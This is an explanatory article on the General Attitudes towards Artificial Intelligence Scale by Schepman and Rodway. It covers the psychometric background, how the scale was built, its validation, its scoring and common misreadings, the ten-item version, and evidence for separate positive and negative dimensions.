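# Measuring General Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence: The Schepman and Rodway Scale, Its Positive and Negative Dimensions, and the Evidence on AI Literacy

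## What does it mean to measure a general attitude toward AI?

The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) is a questionnaire that measures how favourably or unfavourably people view artificial intelligence (AI). Two psychologists at the University of Chester, Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway, introduced it in *Initial validation of the general attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (2020). Respondents rate 20 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and receive separate scores for positive and negative attitudes. Researchers have since translated the scale into several languages and used it in surveys of the general public and particular professions.

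Schepman and Rodway (2022), in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, explain why attitudes toward AI deserve their own measure. People decide whether to buy a laptop or a smartphone, but large companies and governments make many of the decisions to introduce AI. A person may therefore live with a good deal of AI while disliking it, and usage figures will not show that dislike.

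Researchers often ask whether people who know more about AI also like it more. AI literacy is the ability to recognize, understand, use and critically evaluate AI, and researchers measure it by asking people to rate their own knowledge or by testing them. Unlike knowledge questions, attitude questions have no right answers, so researchers need other ways to find out whether an attitude score is meaningful.

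### Attitudes and their objects

Hundreds of definitions of "attitude" exist. Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Attitudes* that the most conventional one comes from the social psychologists Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken, who described a psychological tendency that people express by "evaluating a particular entity with some degree of favor or disfavor". A belief, by contrast, links an object to an attribute, and other people can often check it, as with the belief that water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius. Two people could agree on every fact about a face-recognition system and still disagree about whether it is a good thing.

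Feelings differ from attitudes too. Albarracin and colleagues give the example of a dieter who walks past a bakery and enjoys the smell but remains wary of the cookies. In their view, beliefs and feelings influence an attitude and respond to it but are not parts of it. Researchers still have to use questionnaire statements about beliefs and feelings, and they infer the attitude from the pattern of answers. One GAAIS statement, about new economic opportunities for the country, is close to a belief, while another expresses a feeling: "I shiver with discomfort when I think about future uses of Artificial Intelligence".

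The word "general" has two meanings here. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, call every attitude a general evaluation because it summarizes a person's thoughts, feelings and memories about the object. In the name of the GAAIS, "general" also describes the object, which is AI as a whole rather than a particular chatbot or medical scanner. Respondents must decide for themselves what "AI" means, so one may be thinking of a phone assistant and another of autonomous weapons.

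Measuring attitudes toward something as broad as AI limits what the score can predict. Tormala and Rucker describe the "principle of compatibility", which holds that an attitude predicts behaviour best when researchers measure both at the same level of generality. In a 1974 study, Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen measured attitudes toward being religious and asked about 100 religious behaviours, such as praying before meals and donating money to religious institutions. The attitudes predicted single behaviours poorly but predicted the total across all 100 very well. By the same reasoning, a GAAIS score should be a poor predictor of whether someone will use one particular product, and a better predictor of how that person responds to AI across many settings. Researchers who care about one application often need a narrower instrument. *The use of artificial intelligence in a military context*,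 for example, introduces a separate scale for AI in defence on the grounds that general measures are unlikely to capture the relevant opinions.

Someone who gives AI a middling rating may not care about it, or may see it as both very good and very bad. Psychologists call the second state ambivalence. A single question running from "bad" to "good" cannot distinguish it from indifference, whereas separate positive and negative scores can, at least in principle. In *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, which presents a ten-item version, Schepman and Rodway (2026) take the view that a general scale should capture public ambivalence about AI.

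### Why researchers ask many questions

An opinion poll might ask one question about AI and report the percentage who gave each answer. Psychologists usually prefer a scale, a set of questions (or "items") whose answers they combine. The main reason, given by Boateng, Neilands and colleagues (2018) in *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*, is that using several items lets researchers account for the measurement error in each one.

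A person's answer to any one question can shift by accident, perhaps because they read a word in an unusual way or saw a relevant news story that morning. If these accidents typically push an answer about one point up or down and are independent of each other, they partly cancel when researchers average the answers. The typical error then shrinks with the square root of the number of items, to about 0.45 points with five items and 0.29 with twelve. Errors that push every answer in the same direction, such as a tendency to agree with any statement, do not cancel, however many items there are.

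Several items also cover more of the attitude than one can. A person may welcome AI in medicine and fear it at work, and a question about only one of these would misrepresent their view. Boateng and colleagues recommend starting with at least twice as many items as the researchers intend to keep, including some at the edge of the topic, and then dropping those that perform badly.

Most attitude scales use Likert items, which present a statement and ask people how much they agree, using an ordered set of answers. Items with two or three answer options give less reliable results than items with five to seven, and going beyond seven adds little. Boateng and colleagues recommend seven options when the answers run between two opposite poles, such as disagreement and agreement. The GAAIS has only five, but the difference probably doesn't matter much.

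Some statements are favorable to the object and others are unfavorable, so researchers reverse-score one set to make a high score mean the same thing on every item. On an item with answers from 1 to 5, they replace an answer x with 6 − x. Someone who strongly agrees that AI is sinister gives a 5, which becomes a 1. Schepman and Rodway's Negative subscale is easy to misread because they reverse-score all the negative items, so a high score indicates few concerns about AI.

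### Factors and loadings

Before averaging a set of items, researchers need to know whether the items belong together. Imagine a questionnaire with four statements:

- A: AI will make my life easier.
- B: I enjoy using AI.
- C: AI makes me uneasy.
- D: Companies will use AI against people like me.

After reverse-scoring C and D, a researcher calculates the correlation between each pair of items. A correlation of 1 means that answers to two items rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The results below are invented.

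| | A | B | C (reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | .56 | | |
| C (reversed) | .26 | .22 | |
| D (reversed) | .19 | .17 | .48 |

People who agree with A tend to agree with B, and people who reject C tend to reject D. The links between the two pairs are much weaker. Factor analysis explains such a pattern by assuming that a few unobserved quantities, called factors, influence the answers. An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor, where 1 is a perfect link.

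Suppose A and B load .8 and .7 on a factor that one might call hope, C and D load .8 and .6 on a factor for freedom from worry, and the two factors correlate at .4. The correlation between two items on the same factor equals the product of their loadings, so A and B should correlate at .8 × .7 = .56. For items on different factors, that product is also multiplied by the correlation between the factors, so A and C should correlate at .8 × .4 × .8 ≈ .26. These calculations reproduce all six correlations in the table.

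A single factor could not produce this table. With only one factor, the A–B correlation times the C–D correlation would equal the A–C correlation times the B–D correlation, because each would be the product of all four loadings. Here the first product is .27 and the second is .04.

Squaring an item's loading gives the share of the variation in its answers that the factor accounts for. A loading of .8 means 64% and a loading of .3 means 9%, which is why Boateng and colleagues treat items below .3 as inadequate and report a common recommendation to keep those at .4 or above. Loadings on the GAAIS vary widely. For example, in a sample of 304 UK adults, Schepman and Rodway found a loading of .85 for the statement that AI is sinister and about .3 for the statement that AI systems make many errors.

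Exploratory factor analysis looks for the number of factors that best accounts for people's answers. Its result is a hypothesis, since it may reflect quirks of the particular respondents. Confirmatory factor analysis tests whether a structure fixed in advance, usually with each item loading on only one factor, can reproduce the correlations in new data. Schepman and Rodway ran an exploratory analysis in 2020 and a confirmatory one on new respondents in 2022. Both analyses need enough respondents. Boateng and colleagues recommend ten per item, or 200 to 300 in total, because loadings from small samples are unstable and may not replicate.

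### How consistent the items are

Cronbach's alpha, the most common measure of a scale's reliability, indicates how consistently the items rank people. Its standardized form depends on two quantities, the number of items k and their average correlation r:

alpha = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If r = .38, the formula gives 4.56 / 5.18, or about .88, for twelve items and 1.90 / 2.52, or about .75, for five. An r of .38 is realistic, since Schepman and Rodway reported an alpha of .88 for their twelve positive items. Researchers often accept an alpha of .70 as satisfactory, although Boateng and colleagues prefer at least .80.

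Shortening a scale therefore lowers its reliability even when the remaining items are just as good. If we read alpha as the share of the differences between scores that is not random error, going from twelve items to five roughly doubles the error, from about 12% to 25%. A true correlation of .30 between the attitude and some perfectly measured outcome would appear as roughly .28 with the long scale and .26 with the short one, a loss many survey researchers would accept for a shorter questionnaire. The loss matters more when judging an individual respondent.

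A high alpha does not show that the items measure one thing. If a researcher extended the invented questionnaire to eight items, four of each kind, with the same pattern of correlations, alpha for the total would be about .81 despite the two separate factors. A very high alpha can also mean that the items repeat each other. Juranek and Pochwatko (2026), in *Measurement of General Attitude Toward AI and its Relationship with AI Anxiety*, obtained .94 for a different twelve-item AI scale in Polish and warned that some of its items might be redundant. Alpha also comes from a single sitting, so researchers have to ask people again to learn whether they would answer the same way a month later.

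### How well a structure fits

A confirmatory factor analysis predicts the correlations between all the items on a scale, and the prediction never matches the data exactly. The traditional chi-square test checks whether the mismatch is larger than chance would produce. In large samples, models fail this test because of trivial errors, so researchers also report fit indices, which measure the size of the mismatch. The table shows three indices that recur in the literature on AI attitudes, with the cut-offs that the statisticians Li-tze Hu and Peter Bentler proposed in 1999 and the values that Schepman and Rodway obtained for their two-factor model.

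| Index | What it describes | Usual cut-off | GAAIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI (comparative fit index) | Improvement over a baseline model in which no items correlate; 1 is best | .95 or higher | .987 |
| RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) | Mismatch beyond chance, relative to the model's complexity and the sample size; 0 is best | .06 or lower | .032 |
| SRMR (standardized root mean square residual) | Typical gap between observed and predicted correlations; 0 is best | .08 or lower | .065 |

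The RMSEA can be calculated by hand with the formula in *Enhancing Model Fit Evaluation in SEM* (2023). The 20 items have 190 correlations between them, and the two-factor model estimates 20 loadings and one correlation between the factors. That leaves 169 degrees of freedom, or ways the model could turn out wrong. The chi-square value was 223.08. Subtracting 169, dividing by 304 × 169 and taking the square root gives an RMSEA of .032. The chi-square test rejected the model (p = .003), which illustrates why researchers rarely rely on it alone.

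Statisticians disagree about how far to rely on the cut-offs. Groskurth, Bhaktha and Lechner (2025), in *The simulation-cum-ROC approach*, point out that Hu and Bentler derived them from simulated data with three factors and 15 items, and that Hu and Bentler warned against applying them too widely. Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner (2023), in *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices*, simulated about six million datasets to see how the indices behave under other conditions. For one model with six items and 200 respondents, the right CFI threshold was .813 when the loadings were .40 and .979 when they were .80, with everything else unchanged. A fixed limit of .95 would reject too many correct models in the first case and be too lenient in the second.

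Schepman and Rodway used diagonally weighted least squares, an estimation method suited to ratings from 1 to 5, and their two factors correlate. Groskurth and colleagues found that, under these conditions, CFI and RMSEA were less sensitive to model errors than they were with other estimation methods. They also found that errors in a two-factor model can go undetected. When a third of the simulated items belonged to both factors but the model assigned each to only one, the estimated correlation between the factors rose from its true value of .30 to .54, and the fit looked better than it did with fewer such items. The excellent fit values for the GAAIS are therefore weaker evidence than they appear.

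Groskurth and colleagues recommend that researchers compare rival models, look at where the models fit the data poorly and calculate cut-offs for their own situation. Research on such cut-offs continues. In November 2026, Liu, Liu and Okech published thresholds for particular scenarios in *Calibrating fit-index cutoffs for sparse ordinal CFA*. For now, it seems sensible to trust fit indices more for comparing two models of the same data than for deciding whether a single model is acceptable.

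### Whether the scale measures the right thing

A consistent, well-fitting scale could still measure something other than its name suggests. If the GAAIS captured only a liking for gadgets, its alpha and CFI might be just as high. Researchers examine a scale's validity, meaning whether it measures what it is supposed to, by comparing its scores with other information.

Convergent validity means that scores agree with other measures of the same or a closely related thing, and discriminant validity means that they agree much less with measures of something different. Schepman and Rodway compared the GAAIS with the Technology Readiness Index, an older questionnaire about consumer technology. The Positive subscale correlated at .58 with the index's optimism subscale and at only .20 with its insecurity subscale. The Negative subscale correlated at .22 with optimism and .35 with insecurity. Each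 GAAIS subscale thus correlated more strongly with its counterpart in the index, but no correlation was high enough to make the two questionnaires interchangeable.

Predictive validity means the scores forecast a later outcome, ideally something people do. Many papers use "predict" more loosely, for any statistical relationship between two sets of answers. For example, Schepman and Rodway found that scores on the ten-item GAAIS predicted how comfortable people said they were with seven types of AI application. This is useful evidence, but comfort ratings are also self-reports, which can differ from what people do. Tormala and Rucker recount a 1934 study by the sociologist Richard LaPiere, who found that American hotel and restaurant owners reported far more negative attitudes toward serving a Chinese couple than they showed when the couple arrived.

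A change in attitude may also affect behaviour more at some points on a scale than at others. Tormala and Rucker describe a study of US congressional elections in which voters rated candidates from 1 to 9. Moving from 4 to 6, across the neutral point, made a large difference to whether people voted for a candidate. Differences among clearly favourable or clearly unfavourable ratings made little. If AI attitudes work similarly, half a point on the GAAIS would matter more near the middle of the scale than at either end.

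### Comparing groups

Many studies use attitude scales to compare countries, professions or the same people before and after a course. These comparisons require measurement invariance, meaning that the scale works the same way in each group or at each time. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Measurement Invariance*, discuss invariance as a condition for meaningful comparisons of averages.

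Researchers usually test for measurement invariance in steps. The first is configural invariance, which requires the same items to form the same factors in every group. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains that scores cannot be compared without it. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, where an intercept is the average answer to an item among people who are average on the factor. A difference between group averages reflects a difference in attitude only if scalar invariance holds.

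A translation can easily break this condition. If a translator renders "sinister" as a milder word meaning "strange", people with the same attitude will agree more readily, and their average on that item might be 0.8 points lower after reverse-scoring. That would lower the group's score on the eight-item Negative subscale by 0.1, and a researcher might report that the country worries more about AI.

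Teaching can have a similar effect. A student who learns in class how often language models invent facts may agree more strongly that AI systems make many errors, which would lower the student's Negative score even if they like AI as much as before.

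## How was the Schepman and Rodway scale built, and how is it scored?

Schepman and Rodway first looked through earlier research for the hopes and fears about AI that people mention most, and found a mixture of attitudes. In a 2019 survey of Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, for example, 42% supported AI and 22% opposed it, while 82% expressed caution, such as the view that robots need careful management. Studies of experts, newspaper articles and the British public showed a similar mixture. Schepman and Rodway therefore wrote 16 positive statements about benefits and pleasant emotions, and 16 negative ones about concerns and unpleasant emotions. They kept every statement general, avoiding particular applications, settings or short periods of time.

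In May 2019, Schepman and Rodway recruited 100 UK residents, half men and half women, through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research. They chose workers because AI was likely to affect them at home and in their jobs. Each person received £1.75 for about 19 minutes. The questionnaires contained 11 attention checks, such as the statement that a chair is an animal, and the researchers excluded one man who failed all of them. The remaining 99 were 36 years old on average and included cleaners, teachers, a lawyer and a vet. About half had a university degree, and ten described themselves as professionally qualified computer scientists or IT specialists.

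The instructions defined AI as "devices that can perform tasks that would usually require human intelligence", possibly including robots. This definition is broad enough to cover both a chess program and a surgical robot.

Their answers were as mixed as those in the earlier surveys. Of the 99 people, 86 agreed that AI has many beneficial applications, but only 23 would trust an AI investment system with their life savings. Three-quarters saw AI as a threat to job security, yet only 14 people felt an instinctive dislike of it.

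### From 32 statements to 20

Schepman and Rodway first reverse-scored the negative statements and removed seven whose answers barely correlated with those on several others. They then ran an exploratory factor analysis on the remaining 25. They used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than a factor from random data would, and this left two factors. They let the factors correlate, since people who see benefits in AI might well worry about it less.

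Four statements had loadings below .4 and one loaded about equally on both factors. Dropping these five left 20 statements. Schepman and Rodway had written the 12 on one factor as positive statements and the 8 on the other as negative. The loadings ranged from .41, for the statement that "people like me" will suffer from more AI, to .78, for interest in using AI in daily life. The two factors correlated at .59.

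Cronbach's alpha was .88 for the Positive subscale and .83 for the Negative one. The Positive subscale's alpha is probably higher only because it has more items, since both values imply an average correlation between items of about .38.

The sample was small for this kind of analysis. Boateng and colleagues recommend ten respondents per item, which would have meant 250 people for the 25 statements. Schepman and Rodway acknowledged this but argued that the Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin statistic, a direct measure of sampling adequacy, should take precedence over such rules. It indicates how much of the correlation between items is common to the whole set, and theirs was .86 out of a maximum of 1. However, a good value in one sample does not guarantee the same loadings in another. The statement that AI systems make many errors loaded at .47 in 2019 but at only about .3 in the later sample of 304. The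 two analyses estimated loadings differently, but the later value is below the .4 cutoff that Schepman and Rodway had used to choose their items.

The selection also changed what the scale can detect. Among the 12 discarded statements were the three negative ones that people agreed with most:

- AI threatens job security (75 of 99 agreed).
- AI applications may mine the respondent's personal data (67).
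- AI should not make life-or-death decisions (67).

Schepman and Rodway explain that the worries about jobs and data were common but correlated weakly with the other negative statements. Both people who liked AI and people who feared it seem to have had these worries. Schepman and Rodway removed the three positive statements that people agreed with least, including the one about life savings.

This is a reasonable way to build a scale that ranks people, but it makes the average score a poor guide to how worried the public is. If the statements about jobs and data had stayed in, the average Negative score would have been lower, and the same 99 people would have looked more anxious. The midpoint of 3 is therefore not a natural boundary between liking and disliking AI. Without its hardest statements, the Positive subscale is also probably worse at distinguishing enthusiasts from people who are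 merely favourable.

### What the statements cover

The table groups the 20 statements by their main theme, largely following Schepman and Rodway's categories. The numbers give each statement's position in the published questionnaire.

| Subscale | Theme | Statements | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Usefulness | 2, 13, 14, 16, 17 | Economic opportunities, benefits to society, AI doing better than humans or employees |
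| Positive | Wish to use AI | 1, 7, 18 | Using AI at work, in daily life and for routine transactions |
| Positive | Positive emotion | 4, 5, 11, 12 | AI as exciting or impressive, or as a source of happiness and wellbeing |
| Negative | Concern | 3, 6, 9, 20 | Unethical use, errors, spying, AI taking control of people |
| Negative | Negative emotion | 8, 10, 15, 19 | AI as sinister or dangerous, discomfort, expected suffering |

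Some placements are debatable. "I think Artificial Intelligence is dangerous", for instance, expresses a belief as well as a feeling. Schepman and Rodway also wanted to cover trust, which runs across these themes. The statements about errors and about AI taking control concern, respectively, whether people can rely on AI and whether they can keep it in check.

The Positive subscale is mainly about AI's usefulness, while the Negative subscale is mainly about emotions and dystopian fears, so the two differ in subject as well as direction. For example, the Negative subscale has no statement that AI is useless, and the Positive subscale has no statement about feeling safe with AI to match the Negative one about discomfort.

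### Comparison with the Technology Readiness Index

A new scale is only worth having if existing ones do not already do its job. Schepman and Rodway gave the same 99 people the Technology Readiness Index, the consumer-technology questionnaire, in an 18-item version that Shun Yin Lam, Jeongwen Chiang and A. Parasuraman published in 2008. It has four subscales:

- Innovativeness covers keeping up with new technology.
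- Optimism covers the belief that technology improves life, for example by giving people more control over it.
- Discomfort covers the feeling that ordinary people cannot easily use technical systems.
- Insecurity covers distrust of technology, for example of doing financial business online.

Schepman and Rodway saw innovativeness and discomfort as matters of individual experience, and optimism and insecurity as reactions to technology in society. Because companies and governments often decide whether to introduce AI, Schepman and Rodway predicted that attitudes toward it would correlate mainly with optimism and insecurity. The table shows the correlations. All the negative subscales are reverse-scored, so a high score always means a favourable view of technology or AI.

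| | Innovativeness | Optimism | Discomfort | Insecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive subscale | .42 | .58 | .20 | .22 |
| Negative subscale | .27 | .44 | .27 | .43 |

Several of these correlations overlap because people who are optimistic about technology also tend to be innovative. The researchers therefore used multiple regression, which estimates what each subscale of the index contributes when the other three are held constant. Only optimism significantly predicted scores on the Positive subscale, while both optimism and insecurity predicted scores on the Negative one. Innovativeness, despite its correlation of .42, made no significant contribution once optimism was included.

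The result supports the prediction, although the division into individual and social subscales is open to question. Worrying about online banking, for example, sounds fairly personal. The estimates are also very uncertain, because with 99 people a correlation of .20 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to .38. Even the strongest correlation, .58, means that optimism about technology accounts for only about a third of the variation in Positive scores.

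### Checking the scale against newspaper stories

General attitudes toward AI can rest on very few examples or on an impression from the media, so as a second check Schepman and Rodway tested whether these attitudes matched people's reactions to specific uses of AI. In February 2019 they searched the websites of *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and the *Financial Times* and chose 42 stories about particular applications. They reduced each story to a one-line description of a task, such as "Driving a car" or "Composing music". Participants rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would feel with AI doing each task, then went through the list again and rated how capable AI was compared with humans.

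People were most comfortable with AI translating speech and teaching sign language, where 89 of the 99 gave a favourable answer. They were least comfortable with AI that listens in on homes to predict relationship breakdowns, which 86 people disliked. Psychological counselling and acting as a family doctor were next, and 80 people disliked each. People were usually more comfortable with tasks they thought AI could do well, and average ratings for comfort and capability correlated at .83 across the 42 tasks.

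The exceptions show that people's comfort with AI does not depend only on how capable they think it is. For example, 71 people thought AI was better than humans at using facial recognition to fine jaywalkers, but only 37 were comfortable with this use. Schepman and Rodway suggest that people found it intrusive.

A factor analysis of each set of ratings divided the tasks into roughly the same two groups. One group contains tasks that involve large amounts of data or are easy to automate, such as screening molecules or detecting exam fraud. The other contains tasks that need human judgement, skill or empathy, such as selecting staff. The researchers averaged the ratings in each group and compared these averages with the two GAAIS subscales.

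| | Comfort: data and automation | Comfort: human judgement | Capability: data | Capability: human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 2.77 | 3.89 | 2.34 |
| Correlation with Positive subscale | .65 | .68 | .57 | .52 |
| Correlation with Negative subscale | .46 | .36 | .24 | .18 |

In every comparison, comfort correlated more strongly with general attitudes than perceived capability did. When the researchers put all four measures into one regression, capability did not significantly predict either subscale. Without the comfort ratings, capability predicted Positive scores but still did not significantly predict Negative ones. People who thought AI was good at its tasks tended to see more benefits in it, but they were not clearly less worried.

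Schepman and Rodway give two plausible reasons for the difference. People can be enthusiastic about the future of AI while thinking that current systems are limited, and comfort ratings are closer to emotional reactions than capability ratings are. However, comfort ratings and attitude scores are both evaluations that the same people gave in the same sitting, so some agreement was almost certain. Everyone also answered the attitude statements before the tasks and rated comfort before capability, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones.

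### Scoring the questionnaire step by step

The published version has the 20 statements in a mixed order, plus one attention check. Schepman and Rodway recommend the following procedure:

1. Make sure that the respondent chose "agree" on the attention check, as instructed, and then ignore that item.
2. Turn the answers into numbers, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree".
3. Reverse-score the negative statements, which are numbers 3, 6, 8, 9, 10, 15, 19 and 20, by subtracting each answer from 6.
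4. Average the 12 positive statements to get the Positive score.
5. Average the 8 reversed statements to get the Negative score.

Schepman and Rodway advise against combining the two averages into an overall score, because their analysis suggested that the 20 statements do not measure a single dimension. In the original study, respondents could decline to answer a question. The researchers replaced these missing answers, 1% of the total, with 3, the neutral value.

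Maria, an invented respondent, finds AI useful but distrusts the organisations behind it. Her answers to the 12 positive statements, in questionnaire order, are 2, 4, 3, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 5, 4, 3 and 4. They add up to 45, so her Positive score is 45 / 12 = 3.75. Her answers to the negative statements need to be reversed before they are averaged.

| Statement | Topic | Maria's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
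| 3 | Organisations use AI unethically | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | AI makes many errors | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | AI is sinister | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | AI might take control of people | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | AI is dangerous | 4 | 2 |
| 15 | Future uses cause discomfort | 4 | 2 |
| 19 | People like her will suffer | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | AI is used to spy on people | 5 | 1 |
| Total | | 29 | 19 |

Maria's Negative score is 19 / 8, or 2.38. The 2019 sample averaged 3.60 on the Positive subscale and 2.93 on the Negative, with standard deviations (the typical distance from the average) of .67 and .75. Maria is therefore close to average in her view of AI's benefits, but about three-quarters of a standard deviation more worried than the average respondent.

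### How the Negative score gets misread

A high Negative score means few concerns, so forgetting to reverse the answers gives the opposite result. Without the reversal, Maria's Negative score would be 29 / 8, or 3.63, and she would look less worried than average when she is more worried.

The mistake is hard to spot because average scores tend to be near the middle of the scale. The 2019 average of 2.93 would have been 3.07 without reversal. A reader who sees a Negative average of 3.1 cannot tell from the number alone whether respondents were slightly worried or slightly unworried.

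Published studies contain this confusion. *The relationship between medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* (2026) interprets higher Negative scores in two incompatible ways in one paragraph, first as stronger endorsement of negative views and then as greater tolerance of AI's limitations. A 2025 Italian validation of the GAAIS appears not to have reverse-scored the negative statements, since scores on its negative factor fall as favourable attitudes rise.

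Other researchers reverse the statements correctly but report the results differently. *Determinants of medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence* (2026) uses sums, so Positive scores run from 12 to 60 and Negative scores from 8 to 40. This is harmless because dividing by 12 and 8 recovers the averages, turning Maria's 45 and 19 back into 3.75 and 2.38. *AI literacy and attitudes among maternal and child health nurses* (2026) adds all 20 items into a total between 20 and 100, against Schepman and Rodway's advice. Maria would get 64, slightly above the midpoint of 60, and this total would not show her worries.

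By contrast, *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), a study in which people judged whether faces were real or synthetic, follows the original rules and lists the reversed statements by number. Its alphas were .91 and .85, a little higher than in 2019.

When a paper does not explain its scoring, readers can usually tell from the correlation between the two subscales whether the researchers reverse-scored the negative statements. People who see benefits in AI generally worry about it less, so the correlation should be positive if the statements were reversed and negative if they were not.

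### The ten-item version

In January 2026, Schepman and Rodway published the Short GAAIS-10, a ten-statement version of the scale, because the original twenty take up a lot of space in a survey that also covers other subjects. It keeps the separate Positive and Negative subscales. They chose the ten statements by reanalysing three separate UK samples of about 300 people each, collected in 2021 and 2022, using confirmatory factor analysis, Rasch analysis and their own judgement of what the statements meant.

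Rasch analysis places people and statements on the same line. A person's position is the strength of their attitude, and a statement's position shows how favourable someone must be before they are likely to agree with it. In the 2019 data, for example, the statement that AI has many beneficial applications was easy to agree with, and the one about life savings was hard. With five possible answers, each statement has four thresholds, one between each pair of neighbouring answers. A person exactly on the threshold between "neutral" and "agree" is equally likely to choose either. The probability of choosing "agree" over "neutral" is about 73% for a person one unit above the threshold and about 27% for a person one unit below it.

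Simple averaging assumes that the step from "neutral" to "agree" is equal to the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", and that every statement is equally easy to agree with. *Rasch Analysis in the Development of Self-reported Outcome Measures*, an introduction for designers of health questionnaires, identifies these assumptions as a weakness of older methods that can reduce precision. Rasch analysis estimates the steps from the data, and researchers can use it to find statements that do not fit the model. The standard model assumes that every statement is equally closely linked to the attitude. The full GAAIS does not meet that condition well, since its loadings range from about .3 to .85, and this was a good reason to remove some of its statements.

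Statistics alone were not enough to select the statements, because two statements with nearly the same meaning correlate strongly and tend to do very well in a factor analysis. A purely statistical procedure may therefore keep both and drop a statement that covers a different part of the attitude. Considering what the statements mean helps prevent this.

A new, representative UK sample of 500 people, recruited in 2024, then rated the ten statements. This was a much stronger test than the one in 2019, with five times as many respondents and a closer match to the population. It also came after the release of ChatGPT in late November 2022, whereas few earlier respondents could have used a chatbot of that kind. Factor analysis and Rasch analysis both gave good results, and the two subscales appeared again. Scores also correlated with the Technology Readiness Index. Both subscales predicted how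 comfortable people were with seven types of AI application, which in effect repeated the newspaper check with fewer tasks and a better sample.

Choosing statements that correlate more strongly with each other can recover some of the reliability lost by shortening a scale. In a five-statement subscale, raising the average correlation from .38 to .44 would give an alpha of .80. Matching the original Positive subscale's alpha of .88 would take an average correlation of about .60.

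Switching to the short version partway through a long-running survey can shift the average score even if nobody's attitude has changed. The short version drops half the statements, and some statements are much easier to agree with than others. Researchers can compare averages more safely by rescoring the earlier answers using only the ten statements in both versions.

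## Are positive and negative attitudes two separate dimensions?

Reporting two scores for each person makes sense only if the GAAIS measures two separate things. Schepman and Rodway's first analysis suggested that it does, but they had only 99 respondents and chose the 20 statements using those same people's answers. They therefore ran two more studies in 2021, specifying the two-factor structure in advance.

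### Testing two factors against one

Study 1 had 304 UK adults and Study 2 had 300. All came from Prolific, and none had taken part in the original study. Unlike the original study, neither was limited to workers. Between the two studies, the researchers changed the answer labels "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree" to "agree" and "disagree", because some people who read quickly seemed to have confused "somewhat" with "strongly".

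Schepman and Rodway assigned the 12 positive statements to one factor and the 8 negative statements to another, and let the factors correlate. They compared this model with a simpler one with a single factor for all 20 statements.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 304 | 300 |
| Chi-square, two factors (169 degrees of freedom) | 223.08 | 174.67 |
| p-value of the chi-square test | .003 | .347 |
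| CFI | .987 | .998 |
| RMSEA | .032 | .011 |
| Expected cross-validation index, two factors | 1.007 | 0.862 |
| Expected cross-validation index, one factor | 2.308 | 1.700 |

The RMSEA is much lower in Study 2 because the chi-square exceeds the degrees of freedom by only 5.67, compared with 54.08 in Study 1. Even the strict chi-square test did not reject the Study 2 model, because the mismatch between model and data was no larger than chance would produce.

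The expected cross-validation index estimates how badly a model would fit another sample of the same size, so lower values are better. It includes a penalty for each quantity the model estimates, to keep a more complicated model from scoring better just because it is more flexible. The two-factor model had a much lower value in both studies.

The index can also be used to estimate how badly the one-factor model fitted. It is roughly the sum of the chi-square and twice the number of estimated quantities, divided by the number of respondents. This implies that the one-factor model had a chi-square of about 620 in Study 1 and 430 in Study 2. The corresponding RMSEA values are about .09 and .07, both above the usual limit of .06. A one-factor model is a two-factor model whose factors correlate perfectly, so the two models differ only in that correlation. Letting it fall below 1 reduced the chi-square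 by more than half in each study.

A single factor therefore does not explain how people answer the GAAIS. But the comparison does not show how distinct the two factors are or why the answers divide this way.

### How far apart the dimensions are

People's average scores on the two subscales correlated at .397 in Study 1 and .48 in Study 2, so people who see more benefits in AI tend to have fewer concerns about it.

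Both correlations are too low as estimates of how closely the underlying attitudes are related, because random error in each subscale weakens the link between them. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Cronbach's alpha was .88 for the Positive subscale and .82 for the Negative one in Study 1, and .85 and .82 in Study 2:

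- Study 1: .397 / √(.88 × .82) = .47
- Study 2: .48 / √(.85 × .82) = .57

Confirmatory factor analysis also removes this kind of error, by separating what the statements share from what is particular to each one. The resulting correlations between the factors were .49 and .57, almost the same as the corrected values.

Squaring these correlations shows that the two factors share roughly a quarter to a third of their variance. With a correlation of .49, someone whose view of AI's benefits is one standard deviation more favourable than average would be expected to be about half a standard deviation less worried than average. This prediction would often be wrong, because its typical error is .87 standard deviations, not much less than the error of 1 standard deviation without knowing the person's view of the benefits.

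The estimated correlation could be too high if some statements belong partly to both factors. "I think Artificial Intelligence is dangerous" might be one of these, since people who see many benefits in AI could be less likely to agree with it. Habits in how people use the answer scale could also make the estimate too low. The two studies' estimates also differ slightly. Their 95% confidence intervals, .455 to .528 and .529 to .611, do not overlap, although both samples came from the same website in the same year.

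### Links with attitudes to other technology

Two measures of different things should relate differently to other measures. In Study 1, Schepman and Rodway again compared the GAAIS with the Technology Readiness Index, with three times as many participants as in 2019. The table shows the correlations and the standardized coefficients from a multiple regression.

| | Innovativeness | Optimism | Discomfort | Insecurity |
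|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with Positive subscale | .424 | .576 | .227 | .202 |
| Correlation with Negative subscale | .153 | .217 | .354 | .353 |
| Coefficient for Positive subscale | .169 | .485 | .116 | .055 (not significant) |
| Coefficient for Negative subscale | −.046 (not significant) | .187 | .247 | .235 |

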